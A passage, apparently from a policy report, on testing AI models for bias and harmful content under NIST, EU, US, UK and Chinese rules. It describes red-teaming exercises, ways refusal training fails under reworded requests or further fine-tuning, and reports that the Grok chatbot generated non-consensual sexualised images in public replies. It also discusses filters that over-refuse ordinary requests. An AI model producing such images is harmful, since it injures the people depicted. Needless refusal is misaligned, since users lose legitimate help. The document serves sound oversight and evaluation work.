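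Many real cases are less clear. Suppose a bank's loan officers approved 60% of applicants from one group and 30% from another, and a new model approves 60% and 40%. The model has narrowed the gap, but it is still biased if the standard is equal approval rates. Whether that is the right standard depends on how many applicants in each group could repay. NIST's approach makes its examples hard to dispute, but it doesn't help the bank judge its model.

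### What Measure 2.11 asks for

Measure 2.11 of the AI RMF covers evaluating fairness and bias. The Generative AI Profile suggests five actions under it, which together form a fairly complete testing programme.

One approach is to run benchmarks suited to the product. NIST names the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which includes questions that can't be answered from the accompanying text. A text might mention a grandfather and his grandson and ask which of them was bad with phones. The correct answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that picks the grandfather is relying on a stereotype. NIST asks organisations to document each benchmark's limitations, including the chance that its questions were in the training data.

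Another named benchmark, Winogender Schemas, uses pairs of sentences that differ only in the gender of a pronoun, such as "The surgeon told the patient that he had finished" and the same sentence with "she". If the model takes "he" to be the surgeon and "she" to be the patient, its reading has changed only because of the pronoun. Testers can apply the same idea to almost any task, for example by submitting one CV under two names, or describing the same symptoms for a man and a woman, and comparing the answers. NIST calls these counterfactual prompts and suggests using them in red-teaming, alongside prompts with almost no context, such as "leader" or "bad guys", which leave the model to fill in what such people look like.

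Paired prompts take few resources and don't require access to the model's internals, so an outside tester can use them on an unreleased model. But a model's answers vary between tries, so a difference in a single pair is weak evidence of bias. Paired prompts also reveal only the differences that a tester thinks to try.

The profile's second action is to measure performance separately for each group and subgroup, which takes far more data than an overall score. Suppose the hospital's 1,000 test questions include 50 from Vietnamese-speaking patients and the chatbot answers all 50 safely. By the rule for clean results given earlier, the true rate of dangerous answers for these patients could still be about 6%, far above the hospital's limit. Checking that limit for this group alone would take about 3,000 questions from its patients. Testing ten groups to that standard would take about 30,000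 questions, and more to measure subgroups such as older women within each group.

NIST also suggests field tests to find out how likely members of a group are to encounter biased output, and manual checks of a sample of real conversations for denigrating content. In a separate action, it suggests that organisations talk to the communities a system might affect to identify who is at risk.

The last two actions concern the data itself. Organisations should check how well their training and test data cover each group, which details could act as proxies, how the digital divide may have skewed the data, and how much of it came from other models. Checking the test data matters because a model can score well on a test set that leaves out the same people as the training set. Organisations should also check whether filtering out hate speech has skewed the data. The profile suggests remedies for the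 bias they find, such as re-sampling, which changes how often certain material appears in the data.

For a general-purpose model, only the developer can do most of this review. NIST notes that most developers don't disclose their specific data sources and that the data may be too large for people to vet. The hospital can't inspect the text a licensed model was trained on, and an outside tester with full access to the model's internals wouldn't automatically see it either. Most organisations therefore have to infer what was in the data from how the model behaves.

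### One hiring model that passes and fails

For systems that sort people into categories, such as hired and rejected, NIST suggests general fairness metrics "where appropriate", including demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity. These metrics can conflict even when the data is clean and the developer is honest.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and a model decides who gets an interview.

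| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 60 | 40 |
| Applicants picked | 50 | 30 |
| Qualified applicants picked | 45 | 30 |
| Unqualified applicants picked | 5 | 0 |
| Share of all applicants picked | 50% | 30% |
| Share of the qualified picked | 75% | 75% |
| Share of the unqualified picked | 12.5% | 0% |

Equal opportunity requires the model to pick the same share of qualified people from each group for interviews. The model passes because it picks 75% in both. Demographic parity requires it to pick the same share of all applicants from each group, and it fails because it picks 50% of group A and 30% of group B. Equalized odds requires it to pick the same share of qualified people from each group and the same share of unqualified people. It fails this too, because it picks 12.5% of unqualified people in group A and none in group B.

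Greater accuracy wouldn't make the model meet all three criteria. If the model stopped picking the five unqualified people from group A, it would satisfy equalized odds as well as equal opportunity, but it would still fail demographic parity because the selection rates would be 45% and 30%.

The conflict is mathematical. Let q be the share of a group that is qualified, t the share of the qualified whom the model picks, and f the share of the unqualified whom it picks. The group's selection rate s is

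s = t × q + f × (1 − q).

For group A this gives 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.125 × 0.4 = 0.5, and for group B it gives 0.75 × 0.4 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.3. Now suppose a company insists on both equalized odds and demographic parity, so that t, f and s must all be the same for the two groups. Then

0.6t + 0.4f = 0.4t + 0.6f,

which holds only if t = f. The model would have to pick qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, and the company might as well draw lots.

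So the company has to choose, and the choice depends largely on how far it trusts the label "qualified". If the label is accurate, equal opportunity seems the better measure, since it protects people who can do the job. A company could meet demographic parity carelessly, by picking the best 50 people from group A and any 50 from group B.

But the label for who is qualified can itself be biased. Suppose it came from managers' past ratings, and the managers had underrated 20 capable people in group B. The group then has 60 qualified people, and the model picked 30 of them, or 50%, against 75% in group A. The equal-opportunity test doesn't detect this gap because it uses the same unfair ratings as the model. Demographic parity doesn't use the label, so it still shows a disparity.

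NIST also lists statistical hypothesis tests, which are necessary when groups are small. With 60 qualified people in one group and 40 in the other, the margin of error on the difference between the two 75% figures is about 17 percentage points either way, so the exact match in the table could be due to chance.

NIST doesn't say which metric an organisation should use, and no single metric would suit both a lender and a hospital. But a company that can choose its metric after seeing the results will usually find one it passes. Asking companies to name the metric before the test would be a small addition, similar to the preregistration that the international network of testing bodies recommends.

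### Singapore's test of cultural bias

These metrics don't apply to a chatbot that stereotypes people, because it doesn't pick or reject anyone. Most bias tests for chatbots reflect North American and Western European concerns. In late 2024 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Humane Intelligence tried to address this with a red-teaming exercise across nine Asian countries, including India and Japan.

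IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes an event that brought 54 experts in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies to Singapore. Before the event, the experts met in online workshops and agreed on the three most important kinds of bias in each country. Most were familiar ones, such as gender, religion and region, but the list for India included caste and the list for South Korea included physical appearance, which a test written elsewhere could easily have left out.

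The experts then tested four models under code names: Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya, and AI Singapore's SEA-LION, which was built for South-East Asian languages. They worked once in English and once in a regional language, and the organisers told them to write as ordinary users, without trying to trick the model. Trained annotators judged each answer by guidelines the organisers had designed to match expectations in each country.

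The experts flagged 2,209 answers, and the annotators accepted 1,335 of them as biased, about 25 per expert. Prompts in regional languages produced 69.4% of the accepted answers, and English prompts produced the rest. Gender bias made up 26.1%, bias about race, religion or ethnicity 22.8%, bias about geography or national identity 22.6%, and socio-economic bias 19%. The rest were concerns particular to one country.

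The experts were especially successful at drawing out biased answers with flattering questions, such as which Chinese city was the richest or which South Korean province had the prettiest people. A safeguard that looks for insults would probably let such questions through. The models sometimes did well, for example in acknowledging the funeral rites of an indigenous group on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi, but IMDA counted more failures than successes.

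IMDA treats the figures as indicative. A single prompt was enough to draw out the bias in 86.1% of the successful cases, but that share probably overstates how easily the models show bias. The organisers wanted data they could turn into benchmarks, so the scoring system rewarded single prompts. The language gap partly reflects the experts' fluency. As at DEF CON, none of the percentages is a failure rate. An online follow-up with 308 participants from seven countries produced 1,887 more accepted cases but has the same limitation.

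The exercise is better evidence that such biases turn up in ordinary use, and it supports the lesson from Arlington about testing only in English. All four models date from 2024, and companies have since replaced them or released stronger ones, so the results don't show how biased the models of late 2026 are. The next edition couldn't show this either, because its more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries looked for data leaks from AI applications instead (IMDA, *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, 2026).

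### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has turned much of the advice about data into law, but only for some products. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets its strictest rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those companies use to choose employees, and Article 10 covers the data for these systems.

The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires the data for training and testing a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must suit the people and place the system is intended for, so a hiring tool for Portugal can't rely entirely on American CVs. The provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must examine the data for biases that could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate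 measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. It must also identify gaps in the data and work out how to fill them.

The EU's requirement covers much the same ground as NIST's data review, but it is compulsory. Like NIST, the EU doesn't specify a fairness metric, so whether the hiring model in the table complies depends on how European discrimination law treats its 50% and 30% figures. The phrase "sufficiently representative" will also mean little until standards bodies define it in technical terms, and their work is late.

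A company can calculate figures like those in the table only if it knows which group each applicant belongs to. European data-protection law tightly restricts the use of such information, including ethnic origin and health, so a company might be unable to check for discrimination without breaking privacy rules. The original Article 10 had an exception for providers of high-risk systems. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved the exception to a new Article 4a of the act and extended it to companies that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models.

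To use sensitive data to correct bias, a company must show that synthetic or anonymised data wouldn't work. It must limit access to the sensitive data, protect it with measures such as pseudonyms, keep it from other parties and delete it once it has corrected the bias. It must also record why it needed the data. According to the National Law Review, European data-protection authorities advised in January that such processing should still be allowed only when strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope. The final law keeps the words "strictly necessary".

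Article 4a seems a reasonable compromise, but it may be awkward for outside testers. Because it bans passing the sensitive data to other parties, an independent evaluator would probably have to bring its own test data or have the company run the calculations. Developers of systems that aren't high-risk, such as a general-purpose chatbot, may now use sensitive data to look for bias, but neither Article 4a nor Article 10 requires them to.

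Under the amended act, a company that builds a high-risk product on someone else's model and the model's supplier must agree in writing on the information and technical access the company needs to comply with the law. This gives a European hiring firm a stronger claim to information about a model's training data than the American hospital has under the NIST framework. It is less clear how far the firm must vouch for that data.

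None of these duties applies yet. The July amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU attributed the delay to late standards and a heavier than expected burden on companies. Companies are already permitted to process sensitive data, so they can start looking for bias before the law requires it.

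### The American dispute over "woke AI"

Since 2025, the US federal government has concentrated instead on ideological bias. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), which applies to language models that federal agencies buy. According to the order, ideological biases or social agendas built into models can distort the quality and accuracy of their output, and DEI is among the most destructive of these ideologies. The AI Action Plan, released the same day, told NIST to take DEI out of the AI RMF.

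Agencies may buy only models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, means a model should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, means developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

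Supporters of the order can point to Google's Gemini chatbot, which Google stopped from generating pictures of people in February 2024 after it produced racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Google had wanted to avoid the stereotypes that image generators learn from their data, but ended up with historical errors. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) describes the problem as bias "at the cost of accuracy", which fits this case. Supporters can also argue that a government is entitled to ask for accurate answers from a product it pays for, and that the order doesn't ban companies from selling a different model to everyone else.

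The main objection is that the order itself isn't neutral. It demands freedom from ideology in general but singles out DEI, and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, said that DEI was its main target, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025). Critics can also object that there is no agreed test for "ideological dogmas", so an official could apply the term to any answer he disliked. A company that wants federal contracts has a reason to avoid any answer that might be judged ideological, and since a separate model for the government would be expensive to maintain, it might change the product for all its customers.

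The word "intentionally" in the neutrality principle causes the most trouble for training data. NIST holds that bias often arises without intent. A model that gives worse answers in a minority dialect because its data contained little of that dialect doesn't break the principle, since nobody intentionally encoded the bias. But a developer who corrects the gap is making a deliberate choice about what the model should output, and that choice is subject to the principle. The truth-seeking principle helps a little, because stereotypes are often false as well as offensive.

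The two sides could probably agree on more if they separated corrections that make a model match reality from corrections that make it match an ideal. Suppose 40% of a country's doctors are women, but an image generator shows women in only 10% of its pictures of doctors. Raising the figure to 40% makes the model more accurate, and nothing in the order counts against it. Raising it to 50% shows the country as somebody thinks it should be. Some people would defend that too, arguing that pictures influence which jobs children think are open to them. This is the baseline problem from NIST's footnote, and the dispute over "woke AI" is partly about which baseline a developer may use.

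### What federal buyers ask for

On 11 December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued purchasing rules to implement the order. The rules are milder than the order's title suggests. Axios compared them to ordinary contract terms for high-risk purchases and found that the word "woke" appears only where OMB cites the order's name.

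OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to ask every seller of a language model for its acceptable-use policy, a summary document such as a model card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. An agency that needs more assurance can also ask about the instructions built into the model, the kinds of output that filters block, red-teaming for bias, and the results of the seller's own bias evaluations. Agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights.

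OMB's example of a bias evaluation is a set of "prompt pairs" on political topics. A tester might ask for the best case for a tax cut, then the best case against it, and compare the length, warmth and accuracy of the answers. NIST recommends the same method for race and gender, where the prompts vary the person's group instead of the political position. A model could pass one kind of test and fail the other, and a developer that already runs one could add the other with little extra work.

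If a seller refuses to correct a violation of the rules, the agency can terminate the contract. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies, and in May the Department of Energy (2026) issued mandatory rules for its own contracting officers and those of the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. National-security systems are exempt, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the rules to them where practicable.

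However, OMB doesn't require anyone outside the company to test the model. The agency mostly relies on the seller's own documents and evaluations, so it may learn little about biases the seller didn't look for. The most useful outside evidence may come later, when federal employees flag bad answers through the reporting channel.

Agencies can also ask whether a developer has changed a model to comply with another government's regulations. A company that reworked its training data to satisfy Article 10 might have to disclose this to an American buyer. OMB doesn't treat such changes as violations, but an American official could question changes that European regulators require. The overlap may be short, because OMB's rules expire on 11 December 2027 unless it renews them, nine days after Article 10 begins to apply to hiring tools.

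## How do frameworks deal with content moderation?

On 14 October 2026 Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, published an update on two problems at X, Elon Musk's social network. Ofcom (2026) said X had submitted its first quarterly report on how it handles user reports of suspected hate and terror content. The update also covered Ofcom's investigation of Grok, the chatbot built into X, which people had used to make sexual images of others without their consent.

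"Content moderation" can mean a platform company deciding which user posts to remove, or a company deciding what its own model may output and enforcing that decision. This section uses the second meaning unless the text refers to platforms.

Platforms usually moderate content after users post it, while pre-deployment testing happens before a model is released. Since 29 June, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has required platforms in Britain to take down an intimate image within 48 hours of a report from the person it shows or someone acting for them. A deadline like that does little about images made by a chatbot, because the user can save them as soon as they appear. But a developer can try out its model on thousands of harmful requests before anyone else uses it, whereas a platform can't know in advance what its users will post.

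### Controls on what a model produces

Developers can intervene in the training data, during training, and around the finished model.

Filtering the training data means removing harmful material before the model learns from it. Programs search the data for keywords, classifiers look for what the keywords miss, and people check samples by hand. This is hard to do thoroughly at the scale of modern training sets. NIST cites a report that several commonly used sets contained hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. NIST also warns that capable models can produce such images even after training on clean data. A model that has learned what children and adult nudity look like may be able to combine the two.

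In refusal training, which comes later, the developer gives the model examples of harmful requests with the answers it should give, and rewards it for declining. This changes the model's behavior more than its knowledge, so a request in unfamiliar wording can still get the harmful answer. Refusals can also weaken when a customer trains the model further for an innocent purpose, and NIST suggests checking for this. If the hospital in the earlier example trained its licensed model on old phone logs, it would have to test the refusals again, even if the developer had tested them thoroughly.

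Filters are separate programs around the model. An input filter checks the user's prompt before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the answer before it reaches the user. Some follow fixed rules, such as a list of banned words, and others are models themselves. Output filters are useful against disguised requests, because a prompt can look innocent even when the resulting picture does not. But a filter protects only the service it runs on. Someone who downloads an open model can run it without any filter, so the only remaining safeguards are the filtering of its training data and any refusal training they don't undo.

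NIST also suggests using human moderators where automated systems perform poorly. It asks organisations to assess the health of workers who see violent or sexual material while training and maintaining models.

Refusing too much also does harm. NIST cites studies in which people told chatbots about mental health problems and, when in distress, reacted badly to unhelpful replies. A filter that gives a stock refusal whenever someone mentions "suicide" could hurt the person it is meant to protect.

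### A million prompts through one filter

Harmful requests are rare in ordinary use, so most of the alarms raised by even a good filter are false. If a service receives a million prompts, 1,000 of them harmful, a filter that catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 950 harmful prompts and 9,990 harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
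| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Let through | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |

Fewer than 9% of the 10,940 prompts the filter flags are harmful. If the service blocks every flagged prompt, it refuses more than ten ordinary requests for each harmful one it stops, and still lets 50 harmful ones through. If it sends them to human reviewers instead, the reviewers need about 182 hours at one minute per prompt.

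In general, let b be the share of prompts that are harmful, c the share of harmful prompts the filter catches, and w the share of harmless prompts it wrongly flags. The share of flagged prompts that are harmful is then

c × b / (c × b + w × (1 − b)).

Because harmful prompts are so rare, the rate of wrong flags matters far more than the catch rate. A filter that caught every harmful prompt but still wrongly flagged 1% of the others would raise the share of flagged prompts that are harmful to only about 9.1%. Cutting the rate of wrong flags to 0.1% instead would raise it to about 49%.

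A test before release can easily miss this problem. Testers often use as many harmful prompts as harmless ones, because a realistic mix would contain too few harmful prompts to measure anything. With 500 of each, the same filter flags 475 harmful prompts and 5 harmless ones, so 99% of its alarms are correct. A developer could truthfully publish that figure even though more than nine in ten alarms would be wrong after launch. Readers need the filter's two error rates and an estimate of how common harmful prompts will be.

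A second, slower check on whatever the first filter flags can reduce wrongly blocked requests. If it confirms 95% of the truly harmful prompts and wrongly confirms 10% of the harmless ones, wrongly blocked requests would fall from 9,990 to 999, but harmful prompts that get through would rise from 50 to about 98. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on the harm, so a company might accept it for swearing but should not accept it for instructions on making a nerve agent.

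### Whose prompts the filter blocks

The 1% in the example is an average, and the rate may be much higher for some groups. Suppose 50,000 of the million prompts are in a minority dialect and the filter wrongly flags 2% of them. It would block about 1,000 of those prompts instead of 500, but the overall rate would stay at 1% if the filter did very slightly better for everyone else. A company that checked only the average would miss the problem.

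In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues reported, in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, that classifiers trained on widely used data sets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive when they were in African American English. Part of the bias came from the people who labelled the training examples. When the researchers told labellers which dialect a tweet was in, they were significantly less likely to call it offensive. Those classifiers are old, and the larger models that developers use as filters may have a smaller gap or a different one. A developer can find out only by testing its own filter on the dialects its users write in.

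Keyword lists have a cruder form of the same fault. A list can't distinguish a slur shouted at a stranger from the same word in a victim's account of the attack, or in a joke among members of the group it insults. Filtering training data with such a list removes some of that group's own writing, so the model learns less about the group. NIST therefore advises checking whether hate-speech filtering has skewed the data.

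In smaller languages, safeguards often let too much through instead, as Llama's did in Marathi and Gujarati at the Arlington exercise. Speakers of these languages can therefore have harmless questions blocked because the filter misreads them, while the same filter passes abuse that it would have caught in English.

NIST's suggestions on content moderation are sensible but thin. It suggests that organisations compile statistics on policy violations and takedown requests, analyse transparency reports by demographic and language group, and tell users how to report a problem and what recourse they have. These steps come after release, so the first speakers of a poorly covered language to use the product are in effect testing it.

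### Three content risks in the NIST profile

Three of the 12 risks in the Generative AI Profile are about harmful content as such.

| Risk | Some of NIST's suggested actions |
|---|---|
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Run benchmarks made of hateful prompts; ask communities which uses are unacceptable; re-evaluate safety features after further training |
| Information integrity (false or misleading content) | Check facts in the output; mark generated content so that people can trace it, and measure how often the marking tools err |
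| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Look for such material in the training data; adopt policies and mechanisms that stop the model from generating it |

For all three, NIST suggests filters to prevent "inappropriate, harmful, false, illegal, or violent content". Filters can detect some of these fairly well, but not others. A program can detect whether a picture shows a naked person from the picture alone, but it can't identify a false claim without information about the facts, and when the facts are disputed it would have to apply someone's view of them.

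NIST's example of harm from false content is a synthetic image of an explosion at the Pentagon, which spread widely in 2023 and briefly pushed down the stock market. A film-maker could have a good reason to generate the same image. Labelling it as generated would let the film-maker use it and still warn traders that it isn't real, so for information integrity, labels seem a better tool than blocking. But labels work only if the generator adds them and nobody removes them, and a forger has good reason to use a generator that doesn't add them.

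NIST links its advice on minimum thresholds for release to dangerous, violent or hateful content but not to the other two risks in the table. It may leave out sexual images of children because no level is tolerable, so there is no threshold to set. A developer still has to decide how many test attempts without such images are enough.

The frameworks include no measure of over-blocking. NIST asks organisations to count false alarms in the tools that trace where content came from, but its action on filters doesn't mention harmless content that a filter stops. A company could follow that action and still use a filter that wrongly turned away a tenth of its users. The profile does suggest writing down which kinds of query an application should refuse. If a company published that list, users could at least see when a refusal was a mistake.

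### Grok

The Grok scandal began in the last days of 2025, when users of X found that they could ask the chatbot to undress people in photographs, and it did so in public replies. AI Forensics, a research group, studied 50,000 tweets mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. People wore "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. About 2% appeared to be 18 or younger.

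Minimal attire includes swimwear, so 53% is not the share of images that broke the law. Google's Gemini model estimated the ages, and software can't reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. But even a small number of sexual images of real children would be grave, and the sample covered only one week.

Ofcom wrote to X on 5 January 2026, gave it four days to answer, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, a law written mainly for platforms. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) reports that the duties under examination include carrying out an updated risk assessment before making any significant change to a service. This comes close to a duty to test before release, since a company can hardly assess the risk of an image tool without trying it. A breach could cost X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever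 is greater.

Those duties fall on X as the platform. Ofcom was also looking into whether xAI, which develops Grok, had broken any rules, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. A developer with a standalone app and no social network might escape most of the duties X faces.

X said that it removes illegal content and suspends offending accounts, and that anyone who uses Grok to make unlawful images will face consequences (Gamereactor's *Ofcom escalates Grok probe*). But the company's own model made and posted each image, so the company had a chance to stop it at the prompt and again at the output, before it was posted. Relying on platform moderation would be a reasonable answer if users had uploaded images made elsewhere.

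It is unclear what testing xAI did before release. Users could trigger the fault without a jailbreak, and a tester with photographs of a few consenting colleagues would probably have found it in an afternoon. Either nobody ran that test, or somebody did and the company released the feature anyway. Only the first would be a failure of testing, and more outside testers would not have prevented the second unless someone had to act on their findings. The company's files may show which happened, and in January the European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026.

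Ofcom's case had moved to its decision phase by 14 October, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom had opened the investigation nine months earlier and called it a matter of the highest priority. Nine months is not slow for a regulator that must let the company respond to a provisional decision, but a developer can release several models in that time.

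### Testing for images that are illegal to make

Some of the tests that Grok most needed were against the law. In Britain it is a crime to make an indecent image of a child, and a tester who prompts a model to see whether it will produce one may commit that crime if the model complies. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds such material online and gets it removed, describes this problem in *AI imagery getting more 'extreme' as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025). The Home Office agreed, and the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says that companies are either barred from testing for abuse imagery, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent, or run a serious legal risk if they do, so they can't tell when their safeguards fail.

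Developers could only test indirectly, for instance by checking separately that a model refuses to sexualise adults and that it refuses to undress anybody. Such tests are useful, but they don't show whether the model still refuses when someone combines the two requests.

The government proposed a multi-step solution in November 2025, about six weeks before the Grok images appeared, and Parliament passed it as section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act.

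1. Ministers make regulations that create a defence for authorised testers. Parliament has to approve a draft first.
2. The Secretary of State authorises particular people or bodies. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as candidates, and officials may be testers too.
3. The authorisation carries conditions, and the tester may have to pay a fee to cover the government's costs.
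4. While testing within those conditions, the tester has a defence to a list of offences, which runs from possessing indecent images of children to sharing intimate images of adults without consent.
5. If the tester breaks the conditions, ministers can suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The regulations may also make a breach a crime, with a fine as the maximum penalty.

The conditions have to be strict because the scheme lets people make and hold material that is illegal for everyone else, and leaked test material would further harm any real child it depicted. A minister promised the House of Lords "strict mandatory operational safeguards" (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025)). Section 111 has been in force since 29 June 2026, but testers have no protection until ministers make regulations under it.

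The bigger limitation is that the scheme permits testing but doesn't require developers to do it or give charities a right to see unreleased models. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that the Internet Watch Foundation counted twice as many reports of AI-related abuse material as a year earlier. The Decoder reports that the foundation and the children's charity NSPCC support the plan but want the tests to be mandatory.

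The case for compulsory testing is good. People disagree less about this content risk than about any other, so there is little dispute about what counts as harmful. Careless developers are also the least likely to volunteer. But compulsory testing would need enough authorised testers to cover every image model sold in Britain, and it wouldn't reach an anonymous developer who puts an open model on the internet. Ministers could start with voluntary testing to learn how many testers the work takes, provided they later make it compulsory.

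Another section of the same act gives some companies a reason to test anyway. It is now a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison, to make or supply a tool for generating intimate images of people. An accused company has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to prevent the tool from making such images without consent, which would be hard to prove if it had never tested its safeguards. The offence covers tools that a reasonable person would regard as made or supplied for this use. That description fits "nudify" apps much better than general chatbots, so the offence might not cover Grok.

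### China's question banks

China goes much further, requiring generative AI services that could shape public opinion to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before they open to the public. The national standard for these assessments took effect on 1 November 2025, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, has translated it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

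The standard lists 31 risks in five groups: political and violent content, discrimination, commercial wrongs, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine. Almost all of its provisions include a number.

| What the provider checks | Minimum size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | A random sample, before and after collection | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
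| The model's answers | A bank of 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks | At least 90% free of every risk |
| Questions the model should refuse | A bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | A bank of 500 | The model should not refuse |

According to the website Tech Jacks Solutions, the source of the 95% figure, assessors ask the model 300 questions from the refusal bank and 1,000 from the main one. Providers must update the question banks at least monthly and test again after important changes to the model. They also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it weekly.

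Parts of this are better designed than anything in the NIST profile. The two refusal banks measure both errors in the filter example, so a provider can't pass by blocking everything. The banks must cover every language the service supports, which would expose the gap that the Arlington testers found in Llama. The 90% figure applies to the model's answers before any filtering, so users should see fewer bad answers than it implies.

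A model could still meet the pass marks with no safeguard against one entire category of danger. The refusal bank needs only 20 questions on each of its 17 risks, and a random sample of 300 from the bank's 500 questions would include about 12 of those 20. A model that wrongly answered all 12 but made no other mistakes would still refuse 96% of the sample and pass. Requiring a minimum score in each category would close this gap with little extra work.

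CSET also doubts whether the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how quickly they replace their models.

### Are official content tests censorship?

The first group of risks in the Chinese standard covers violations of "socialist core values". It includes terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography, which concern many governments, but also incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, and undermining national unity. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* makes the same distinction about an earlier version of the requirements. It describes risks such as algorithmic bias as widely recognised abroad, and links the guidelines on China's history and political system to the country's tightly censored internet.

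The refusal banks increase this pressure, because the questions that a model should answer must include some on China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs". A chatbot can fail one test by dodging a question about the Communist Party's past and another by answering it candidly, so the only safe response is to give the approved answer.

Critics of official content tests can argue that such tests lead to this. A government that has built a question bank for terrorism needs only new questions to test for dissent. Censorship through testing before release is harder to see than ordinary censorship because the model never produces the content, so nobody deletes a post and no author complains. Even without a hostile government, a company that faces fines for harmful answers but not for needless refusals will make its model refuse too much. When British ministers condemned the Grok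 images, Musk accused them of looking for an excuse for censorship.

The accusation of censorship is weak in Grok's case. Ofcom says it is "not a censor" and doesn't tell platforms which posts or accounts to take down. It judges whether a company took appropriate steps against material that is already illegal. The testing defence is even narrower, because it concerns images that Parliament had already banned. An authorised tester, such as a charity checking that a chatbot won't undress a child, finds out only whether a model will make these images, which doesn't make any opinion harder to express.

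Another part of the usual reply is that developers already decide what their models will say, by rules that users mostly can't see or vote on. An official test with published criteria can be easier to challenge than a company's private policy. The Chinese standard partly supports this, since anyone can read the 31 risks it lists and object to them, though objecting is harder inside China.

Publication therefore isn't enough. The objection seems right about political and historical content, and it has force for misinformation, where officials would have to decide what is true. It applies to democracies too, as the American order on "woke AI" shows. The objection has little force for content that is criminal whoever makes it. Hate speech is harder, because some of it is a crime in Britain but most of it is protected in the United States, so a single official test could not serve both countries.

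## What do laws and agreements require?

China requires generative AI services to pass an assessment before they open to the public. As of 5 December 2026, no law in force in the European Union or the United States requires developers to let outsiders test a frontier model before release. The EU comes closest, with a voluntary code that companies can use to show they comply with a binding law. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028. California has begun to regulate AI auditors but does not require frontier developers to hire one.

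### Auditing a company and testing a model

Lawmakers use words such as "audit", "assessment" and "verification" loosely, but it matters whether the outsider examines the model or the company's controls over it. Suppose a developer promises in its safety policy to test whether every new model can help with biological weapons, and to have a senior manager approve the results before release. An auditor would look for the test records and the manager's approval. If both exist, the company passes, even if the test was 50 easy questions. An outside tester would ask harder questions and might find a danger missing from the records, but probably wouldn't notice that the manager had approved the release before the results arrived.

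California lawmakers narrowed the definition of an audit while drafting SB 813, a 2026 law about auditors. An earlier draft, described in a California Assembly analysis, allowed an audit to be an assessment of a model against an advanced safety standard. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, covers only audits of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law, so an auditor could complete one without prompting the model.

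Audits and tests overlap when the control being audited is software. The only good way to find out whether a jailbreak filter works is to attack it, as UK AISI did with OpenAI's and Anthropic's. An audit of controls could therefore include serious testing if the auditor had enough skill and access, but a law that mentions only controls doesn't guarantee such testing.

### The EU's duties for the most capable models

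The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models, including by red-teaming, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and secure the models. The act lets them do all of the testing themselves. The European Commission's list of systemic risks includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

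Companies that sign the safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their systemic-risk models, in addition to their own testing. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience testing models and adequate information security.

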